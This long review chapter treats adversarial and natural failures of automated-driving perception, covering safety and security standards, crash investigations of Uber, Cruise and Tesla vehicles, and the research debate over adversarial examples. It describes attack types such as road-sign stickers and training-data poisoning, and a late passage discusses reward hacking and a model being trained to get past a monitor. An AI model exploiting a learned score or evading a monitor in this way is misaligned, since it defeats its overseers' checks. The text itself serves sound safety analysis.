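This can change the result. Abbaspour and colleagues, of the chip company Qualcomm, describe a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads but leaves them responsible for the car. If the perception software wrongly decides that a road is suitable, a driver may let go when the car still needs steering. Their HARA rated this hazard QM with severity and controllability both in class 2, which the addition rule allows only if exposure was in class 1 or 2. Under ISO 21448, the severity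 and controllability ratings were enough to require a further assessment of the remaining risk.

Frequencies return in that assessment. Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, in which the car sometimes brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. The limit in the example is that this must happen no more often than people cause rear-end collisions. If all vehicles together travel M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, the average distance between collisions is

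B = M / A

With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. If false braking happened once every B kilometres on average, the chance of driving τ kilometres without any would be exp(−τ/B), which falls to 5% when τ is about three times B. A test fleet would therefore have to drive about 6 million kilometres without false braking to show, with 95% confidence, that the system meets the limit.

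The calculation assumes that the events are independent and that their number grows in proportion to distance. This is reasonable for dirt, glare and shadows, but 6 million kilometres without an event can't be used to predict what will happen after somebody publishes a pattern that triggers the brakes. That case is outside the scope of ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats. Which standard applies to a sticker on a road sign may therefore depend on whether a child put it there for fun or an attacker designed it to fool the car.

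### Threats instead of hazards

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity in road vehicles through threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers list the assets worth protecting, such as the integrity of sensor data, and describe how an attacker could compromise each one. They rate each attack's impact and its feasibility, which depends on factors such as the time, expertise, equipment and access required. They combine the two ratings into a risk level and decide whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk. The standard does not prescribe a test for adversarial inputs, so the analysis covers them only if an engineer lists them as a threat.

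The German car industry association's volume on risk analysis (VDA, 2025) has separate sections on HARA, SOTIF and TARA, and a robustness failure could belong in any of them.

### One weakness, rated twice

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied both HARA and TARA to the same system, a deep network that turns camera images into a list of objects or a labelled map of the scene. They considered five weaknesses, including lack of robustness. The car is at least at Level 3 of the industry's automation scale, where it drives itself in some conditions but may ask a person to take over. This is how the two methods treat the robustness weakness:

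| Method | What goes wrong | Rating | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARA | a crafted input causes a misclassification, leading to a crash or missed detection | controllability C3, because no driver can step in at Level 4 and above | a safety goal: keep perception robust against manipulated inputs and surroundings |
| TARA | an attacker places a crafted object in the scene | feasibility medium (needs physical access), risk high | robust training, detection of attacks |
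| TARA | an attacker adds manipulated images to the training data | feasibility high ("easy injection"), risk high | monitoring of the training data |
| TARA | a sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | feasibility medium (needs physical proximity), risk high | physical robustness, adversarial training |

The weakness takes up one row in the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and three in the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), because a security analyst needs to know where the attacker gets in. Only the TARA includes poisoning. The HARA also describes an attack, which is unusual for a method built around malfunctions, but it has no field for how difficult the attack would be.

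The two methods also disagree about urgency. With S3 and C3, the ASIL depends entirely on exposure:

| Exposure | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL when severity and controllability are both 3 | A | B | C | D |

The TARA's "high" rating does not depend on how often anything happens. When perception is too slow, the HARA assigns the worst controllability class, because no driver could override the car in time. The TARA rates late output as a low risk and accepts it with monitoring, on the grounds that the delay is an internal issue. A company that did only the TARA could therefore leave a serious hazard in place. Implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, have a relatively low effect on safety but pose a higher security risk, according to Pavlitska and colleagues.

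The ratings are open to question, and Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge basing them on their own judgement instead of incident data or a panel of experts. They call poisoning easy, but an attacker would first need access to the carmaker's training data. They also exclude the training pipeline from their list of relevant assets, then include an attack on the training data under another heading. Their reason for C3 doesn't cover Level 3, where a person is supposed to be available to take over. C3 may still be right for Level 3, since a network that is confidently wrong wouldn't trigger a takeover request.

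Pavlitska and colleagues define these weaknesses as inherent to deep networks. They attribute the lack of robustness to fragile linear boundaries in high dimensions and cite Ilyas and colleagues, but this is much closer to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. Neither group's explanation is limited to deep networks, so under either one, replacing the network with a simpler classifier would not remove the weakness.

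### An attacker has no frequency

HARA can treat the fault and the driving situation separately because they are normally independent. In an invented example, a car misses one stop sign in 10,000 by chance, and at one junction in 100 a missed sign would send it into the path of a lorry. The two coincide at one junction in a million. An attacker, however, would put the sticker up at a junction with lorries. Such junctions are no more common than before, but the car may now miss the sign every time it reaches the one with the sticker.

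Engineers still have to assign an exposure class, and they can defend almost any choice. "Driving towards a stop sign" is a common situation, so the hazard may reach ASIL D. If they instead describe the situation as "driving towards a stop sign that somebody has doctored", it is extremely rare, and the same hazard falls to ASIL A or out of the scheme. The second description also treats the cause of the error as part of the driving situation, which understates the hazard after an attack.

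Always assuming the worst would avoid the problem, but even the best robust image classifiers make too many errors under attack for anyone to claim honestly that such a network meets the strictest requirements by itself. The designer would have to rely on other parts of the car, such as maps or a second type of sensor.

Exposure is hard to rate for automated cars even without an attacker, because a car's own decisions affect the situations it gets into. A car that slows down in fog, for example, makes some dangerous situations rarer. Partly for this reason, *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, 2020) proposed changing HARA for automated cars by setting a maximum frequency for each class of harm. This is an improvement for accidents, but it still requires a frequency estimate, which nobody has for attacks.

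TARA's feasibility rating fits attacks better because it is based on the effort an attacker needs. But it can't be compared with an accident rate, so a company can't add the risk from attacks to the risk from fog and check the total against a limit. The rating also goes out of date, because once somebody publishes a pattern that works, an attacker needs only a printer. And a single rating for "stickers" hides the large differences between products that the commercial sign tests found.

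### Standards written for machine learning

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives carmakers detailed instructions for trained models. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 to help provide them. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be issued faster than a full standard. This one adapts ISO 26262 for AI systems that malfunction and ISO 21448 for those that work as designed but perform inadequately. It covers a model's whole life, from collecting data to monitoring cars on the road.

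ISO/PAS 8800 mostly provides a framework for dealing with adversarial inputs. Pavlitska and colleagues list robustness testing, redundancy and data augmentation among its recommended measures, and Hodge and colleagues report that it requires developers to generate artificial edge cases to find the limits of a model's robustness. The document does not prescribe how to do this because, ISO explains, AI changes too quickly and has too many uses for detailed requirements. It concentrates on machine learning but, according to its scope, does not cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail. A random forest in a braking system would therefore have to meet the same requirements as a deep network.

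ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hazard and risk analysis to the older standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this arrangement because it assumes that engineers have already turned an acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the AI component. The framework argues that the older standards do not supply such a figure at Level 3. The gap is wider for attacks, because HARA has no meaningful exposure to start from, ISO 21448 excludes attackers, and TARA produces "high" or "medium" instead of a rate. None of them gives the developer of a perception network a target for robust accuracy.

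Engineers may have to adjust safety requirements that an AI system can't meet, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). This is sensible if the adjustment keeps the car off roads it can't handle, but harder to justify if it means accepting more errors because the network can't do better. The document may soon change, since ISO moved it in February 2026 to the stage for texts due for revision.

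In the United States, ANSI/UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out how to argue that an autonomous product is safe. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it names adversarial vulnerability as a problem and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. It is therefore more direct about attacks on networks than ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, but like them, it does not set a minimum robust accuracy.

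The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the most specific to robustness, and it applies to neural networks in any industry. Part 1, which *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists as a 2021 technical report, surveys methods for assessing robustness, including statistical tests, trials with experts or users, and formal methods, which include certificates. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods. The series helps engineers choose and report a test but leaves others to set the pass mark. ISO/PAS 8800 mentions Part 1 only as a source of additional guidance.

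Pavlitska and colleagues' table of standards has two wrong dates. It lists both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 24029 under 2022, but the paper's reference list correctly dates them to 2024 and 2021. The error about ISO/PAS 8800 matters more, because readers could conclude that carmakers got guidance on machine learning in the same year as ISO 21448, when they actually waited more than two years longer.

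### What a robustness test can prove in an assurance case

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 call for an assurance case, known as a safety case when it concerns safety. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The developer starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones, and supports each with evidence. A recent version of this method, Assurance 2.0, adds defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. The developer has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

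Part of an invented case for a car that must stop at stop signs might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| the network recognises slightly altered signs | accuracy under an adaptive attack with a stated budget | a stronger attack may exist, and a sticker exceeds the budget |
| no change within the budget alters the label of these test images | certificates | they don't cover new images |
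| stickers rarely hide a sign from the complete car | test drives past stickered signs | the stickers were designed for other models |
| the car stops even if the camera misses the sign | tests with map data and the camera's sign output switched off | the sign may be newer than the map |

Robustness tests are most useful for the first two claims, which concern the model. They are less useful for the third, because the car's memory of signs can change the outcome. The fourth claim hardly depends on the network and may be the strongest protection. A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, since a single reproducible attack on the complete car disproves a claim that the car always stops.

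In 2020, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues listed brittleness as one of nine safety concerns about deep networks for perception, along with unreliable confidence scores and performance measures that ignore safety. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach further. Organising the work by concern keeps robustness from being treated as a substitute for the other concerns. A network that resists every small pixel change can still be dangerous if its training data contained too few images of wheelchairs.

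Chen and colleagues review AMLAS, a method for building a safety case while developing a machine-learning component. AMLAS requires new kinds of evidence, including robustness evaluations, but they note that this evidence takes a lot of work to produce and check, and that the method focuses on the period before release. They also warn that developers sometimes draw safety-case diagrams to document decisions they have already made. Robustness results are especially open to this because the developer chooses the attack and its budget. Asking someone outside the project to design an adaptive attack would be a better way to look for reasons to doubt the safety case.

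Some developers want a single number for reliability. One way to get it is to divide the possible inputs into groups and add up

P(error) = Σ pᵢ rᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of inputs in group i and rᵢ is the error rate within it. Robustness tests can help to estimate rᵢ for rare groups, such as signs with graffiti, that few test drives will encounter. The shares pᵢ have to come from data on normal use. If stickered signs make up one in 10,000 signs and the network misreads 60% of them, they add only 0.006 percentage points to the overall error rate. At the junction an attacker chooses, the error rate is 60%.

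Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, make a similar assumption when they estimate reliability from driving records. They model each decision as coming from a stable pattern of use, but acknowledge that this is only approximately true because successive decisions in a drive are related. They found that failure counts that don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms can lead an assessor to dangerously overestimate the software's reliability, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An attack creates a more basic problem because it changes the pattern of use as soon as it begins.

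### Aviation guidance

Aviation also separates failures from attacks. European rules for large aircraft require a catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable, usually taken to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and expanded it in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not full autonomy.

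EASA's central idea is learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data, the training process and the finished model. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the data represent them. They then check that small changes to the input don't cause large changes to the output, and that the model keeps working in adverse conditions. EASA covers deliberate attacks under a separate objective on information security, where it expects applicants to identify threats specific to machine learning.

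The guidance covers training and testing a model in more detail than the main text of ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, and it accepts formal methods as a possible source of evidence. It does not solve the problem of frequency, because a limit of one failure in a billion hours is no easier to apply to an attacker than an exposure class is. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

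### The EU AI Act and type-approved cars

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, though it sets no minimum score. It covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in one paragraph and attacks in the next. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and to inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples.

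The Act originally scheduled these duties to apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Neither date directly affects most cars. Before selling a new model in the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval, in which an authority checks the design against vehicle regulations. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts products covered by those regulations, along with civil aviation, from nearly all of the Act's requirements, including Article 15. The Act does require the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the Act as mandating robustness in high-risk applications such as automated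 driving.

UN Regulation 155, a type-approval rule that has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024, requires manufacturers to run a system for managing cybersecurity risks and to assess the threats to each type of vehicle. Many use ISO/SAE 21434 to do this. A manufacturer can include doctored road signs in that assessment, but the regulation doesn't specify how often a car must still read them correctly.

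## Investigations of perception failures in deployed vehicles, 2016–2026

Two US agencies investigate crashes in which a deployed vehicle's perception failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and looks for safety defects, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis.

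### A trailer across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, which controls speed and lane position. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the truck was turning left across the car's side of the highway.

Tesla and the NTSB explained differently why the car did not brake. Tesla said its cameras had failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from a bright sky, as the Tesla news site Teslarati reported. The NTSB found that Autopilot was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and could not do so, according to the trade magazine New Equipment Digest. A darker trailer might have saved the driver if Tesla's account is complete, but a classifier that coped better with glare might have made no difference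 if the system was never meant to detect crossing trucks.

Tesla's design let drivers use Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic and stop paying attention for long periods. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation as the probable cause, according to Goldin's *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*. The agency also warned that drivers could keep misusing such systems unless the systems operated only in the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot struck a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver also died, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

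### Changing labels in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, which used a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the system reported no sensor failures.

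NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system computed from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
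| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its tracking history, a record of where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, the system expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to keep driving along that lane. Each time the label changed, the system ignored the earlier history and started again. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary.

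If a pedestrian is 6 metres from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, she will be 4.5 metres away a second later. From those two positions, the system can calculate that she will reach the lane in three more seconds. But if her label changes in between, the system uses only the second position and cannot calculate her speed.

Keeping the tracking history would not have fixed every prediction. At 2.5 seconds before impact, after the label had briefly stayed "bicycle", the system combined the short history with its goal for bicycles and wrongly predicted that Herzberg would move along the next lane. The correct label would have helped more, but the system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that she would cross only if it kept labelling her a pedestrian and measured her speed. The NTSB concluded that the design did not take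 jaywalking into account, though Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### A second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to react, but it didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

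After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Because braking could not prevent it, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly before the impact, mostly for a planned right turn at the next junction.

A rough calculation shows what the limits cost. At 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 metres away and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to

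√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 mph. Building up the braking no faster than 5 m/s³ would have left it at about 35 mph. Both figures ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. It found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them, by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so it probably overstates how well the Volvo system would have worked.

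The operator had been looking at her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators poorly and failing to deal with their growing complacency, and it blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes.

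The NTSB discussed the changing labels outside that list, in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it should have expected in an experimental system. This is a reasonable way to judge a test car, where other safeguards are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also made the Volvo's emergency braking available again. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

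### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco who was crossing against the signal, and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the published investigation:

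| Seconds from the car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian could meet, but the software does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | the car stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | she enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | the car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | the car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
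| 1.78 | the car stops |
| 1.83 | the car starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | the car stops for good, with the pedestrian underneath |

In the last two seconds before the collision, the Cruise robotaxi classified the pedestrian only intermittently. It braked because something was in the road ahead, not because it still recognised a person. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) overstates the car's performance in those seconds by summarising Exponent as finding that it accurately detected, classified and tracked her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her entirely by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

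The car misjudged the impact partly because its own body blocked much of the lidar's view of the area just in front of it. Only the pedestrian's raised leg was in the lidar's view immediately before the collision, according to a passage of the technical report quoted by The Autopian. Her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

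The car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which caused further harm because Cruise had programmed it to pull out of traffic after one. It began to move a twentieth of a second after stopping, and was already moving when staff at a remote assistance centre connected. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian nearby and then lost track of her. It stopped early only because it detected a problem with its own movement, caused by one of its wheels spinning against her legs. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

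Exponent found no hardware or software fault, which Koopman cites as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as faults. For NHTSA, however, a design that works as intended can still count as a defect. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) reports that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 because they could pull over after a collision when they should stay still. Cruise said a car with the updated software would have stayed still on 2 October. The recall therefore addressed the second injury but not the late braking before the first impact. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

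Investigators also depended on Cruise to tell them about the dragging. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise staff intended to play a full video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

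### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver has to supervise it. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021, it also introduced software to detect poor camera visibility.

NHTSA is investigating whether that detection software works. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles are affected and lists nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related.

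In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The perception error is that FSD misses a vehicle in glare, fog or dust. The alleged defect is that the software also fails to detect when its cameras are impaired. A driver who is warned in time can brake, so the harm from the first error depends on the quality of the warning. Because Tesla relies on cameras, no radar remains to detect the vehicle when they are blinded.

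The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert may annoy drivers less, but it is easier to miss. NHTSA also requests the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. An outside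 engineer would need these figures to judge the system's perception.

The investigation was still open on 6 August 2026, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those about the radar document, the individual crashes and false braking. Tesla said it needed more time to locate and compile the material, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

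### Braking for nothing

NHTSA reached a different result in its investigation of phantom braking, in which Teslas slowed suddenly on an open road. It opened the case in February 2022, and its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) estimated that 416,000 vehicles were affected. The number had risen to 695,000 when the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026.

A car travelling at highway speed with cruise control, Autopilot or FSD engaged typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead, and many reported sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, but no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in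 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

NHTSA closed the unwanted-braking case because of a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but it explicitly did not rule out a defect. Thousands of braking errors led to no recall, while nine crashes led to an investigation of 3.2 million vehicles. This makes sense if the agency assesses harm instead of counting errors. A driver can correct unwanted braking after it starts, but a driver who doesn't know the car has missed a vehicle may have no time to react.

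The two cases may share a cause. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data on phantom braking matched the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. This invented example describes software that watches 100,000 short stretches of driving for poor visibility, which is present in 100 of them:

| Setting | Poor visibility detected | Poor visibility missed | False alarms |
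|---|---|---|---|
| sensitive | 95 | 5 | 1,998 |
| less sensitive | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Most drivers would prefer the less sensitive setting on an ordinary day because it removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also misses eight times as many dangerous stretches. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether its efforts since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility involved a similar trade-off. Uber made a similar choice in Tempe when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

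### Testing with noise, blur and fog

Researchers can test for natural disturbances without waiting for bad weather. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 computer-generated effects to ordinary test photographs, among them noise, blur, snow, fog and changes in contrast, each at five strengths. For each effect, they add up a model's error rates at the five strengths and divide by the total for AlexNet, the older image network. This adjusts for the fact that some effects are harder than others:

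corruption error = (sum of the model's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

If a model's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 45%, 50% and 65%, they add up to 225. If AlexNet's add up to 375, the model's corruption error for fog is 60%. The final score is the average over all 15 effects.

The test applies an effect such as fog without using information about the model, so the score measures typical performance under that effect rather than performance in the worst case an attacker could find. A model that scores well against attacks may still score poorly on this test. In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training helped with random noise but hurt with severe changes in contrast. Since fog lowers contrast, an adversarially trained network could do worse in fog than an ordinary one. Engineers therefore need to test each condition separately.

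A score for single pictures would have missed much of what went wrong in Tempe, where the weather was fine and the trouble came from labels that kept changing. Hendrycks and Dietterich's second test is closer to that problem because it counts how often a model's label changes over a sequence of slightly different frames. But it tests only the classifier. The changing labels led to a fatal error because Uber's system discarded the tracking history, which only a test of the complete system would have exposed.

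### Recognising an attack after a crash

Investigators did not name an attacker as a cause in any of these cases. The closest events in the records are two incidents in which a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped Uber test car, from a list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving those cars. But a few investigations can't show how often attacks happen, especially when agencies opened them because of a death, a pattern of complaints or a particular kind of weather.

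An attack could also look like an ordinary failure. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers light sources that keep the software from classifying objects properly. A lamp deliberately aimed at a camera would fit that definition as well as the sun does. To tell an attack from an ordinary failure, an investigator needs recordings from the car and a reason to examine the scene for signs of tampering.

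The quality of those recordings varies. Uber gave the NTSB a playback of its sensor data, which let the agency describe the Tempe crash second by second. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. If someone removes a sticker from a sign before the police arrive, the car's camera recording may be the only evidence that the sticker was there.

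## The argument over whether this is a safety problem, 2016–2026

AI safety researchers have counted adversarial inputs among their problems for about ten years, although no crash investigation has yet identified an attacker. Critics reply that most of the research concerns attacks nobody has a reason to carry out. Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. Kathrin Grosse studied how companies think about attacks on their models and found that practitioners often confuse safety with security, according to *Security of Machine Learning*, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues' report on a 2022 seminar.

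### When the optimiser is not an attacker

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents. One of its five problems is distributional shift, in which a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained in. For example, a robot that learned to clean offices might do something dangerous in a factory. The paper treats attacks by malicious people as a neighbouring topic, but adversarial inputs also appear in its discussion of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. If the score comes from a learned model, the system may find inputs that the model scores too highly.

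In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues grouped rare extreme events and deliberate attacks under robustness. They urged researchers to look beyond tiny pixel changes and argued that a learned objective must hold up against the system that optimises it.

Suppose a learned score rates plans correctly except for one in 1,000, which it rates far above all the others. Someone who picks a plan at random gets a misrated one 0.1% of the time. A system that generates 10 plans and takes the highest-scoring one gets a misrated plan about 1% of the time. With 1,000 plans the figure is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. The score is equally accurate in every case, and nobody intends any harm. A monitor, a model that checks another model's behaviour, has the same problem if training rewards the other model for getting past it.

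In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They add that the problem isn't specific to neural networks, or even to machine learning, since an adversary can also fool a hand-written program or a person.

A system that searches for high-scoring plans is not limited to small changes to an existing plan, unlike image attacks that may alter each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Research on small changes helps with this problem only if resistance to them carries over to large changes, and the evidence that it does is poor.

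### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed well over fifty papers on defending against small changes. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a random input and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would have to accept those rules, and sorted the possibilities by what the attacker is free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
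|---|---|
| a change that nobody can notice | none found |
| any change that preserves the content | a pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| anything that doesn't look suspicious | a disguise for a face-recognition camera with guards nearby |
| anything that carries a certain content | spam or malware |
| anything at all | a fake face for unlocking a stolen phone |

People watching a pirated sports match will put up with cropping or a wide border, so the pirate doesn't need to alter the video subtly. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and last longer before somebody finds it.

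An attacker can also submit unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences raise the error rate on such inputs, which makes this "test set attack" easier.

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a network that resists small changes to an image also resists other kinds of changes. They attacked Madry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ limit on how much each pixel could change. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, and kept the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In a cruder attack that required no knowledge of the network, they drew a line at random across the digit, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

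Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of its argument and set out his own view in a separate passage. He thought the total number of errors mattered less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method picks out a single altered version of each image, a vanishingly small share of all possible images, but it usually works on an undefended model. Goodfellow wanted designers to estimate how often attacks will happen and choose a model accordingly. If a defence costs L points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains G points under attack, it makes fewer errors overall when attacks are more than

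L / (L + G)

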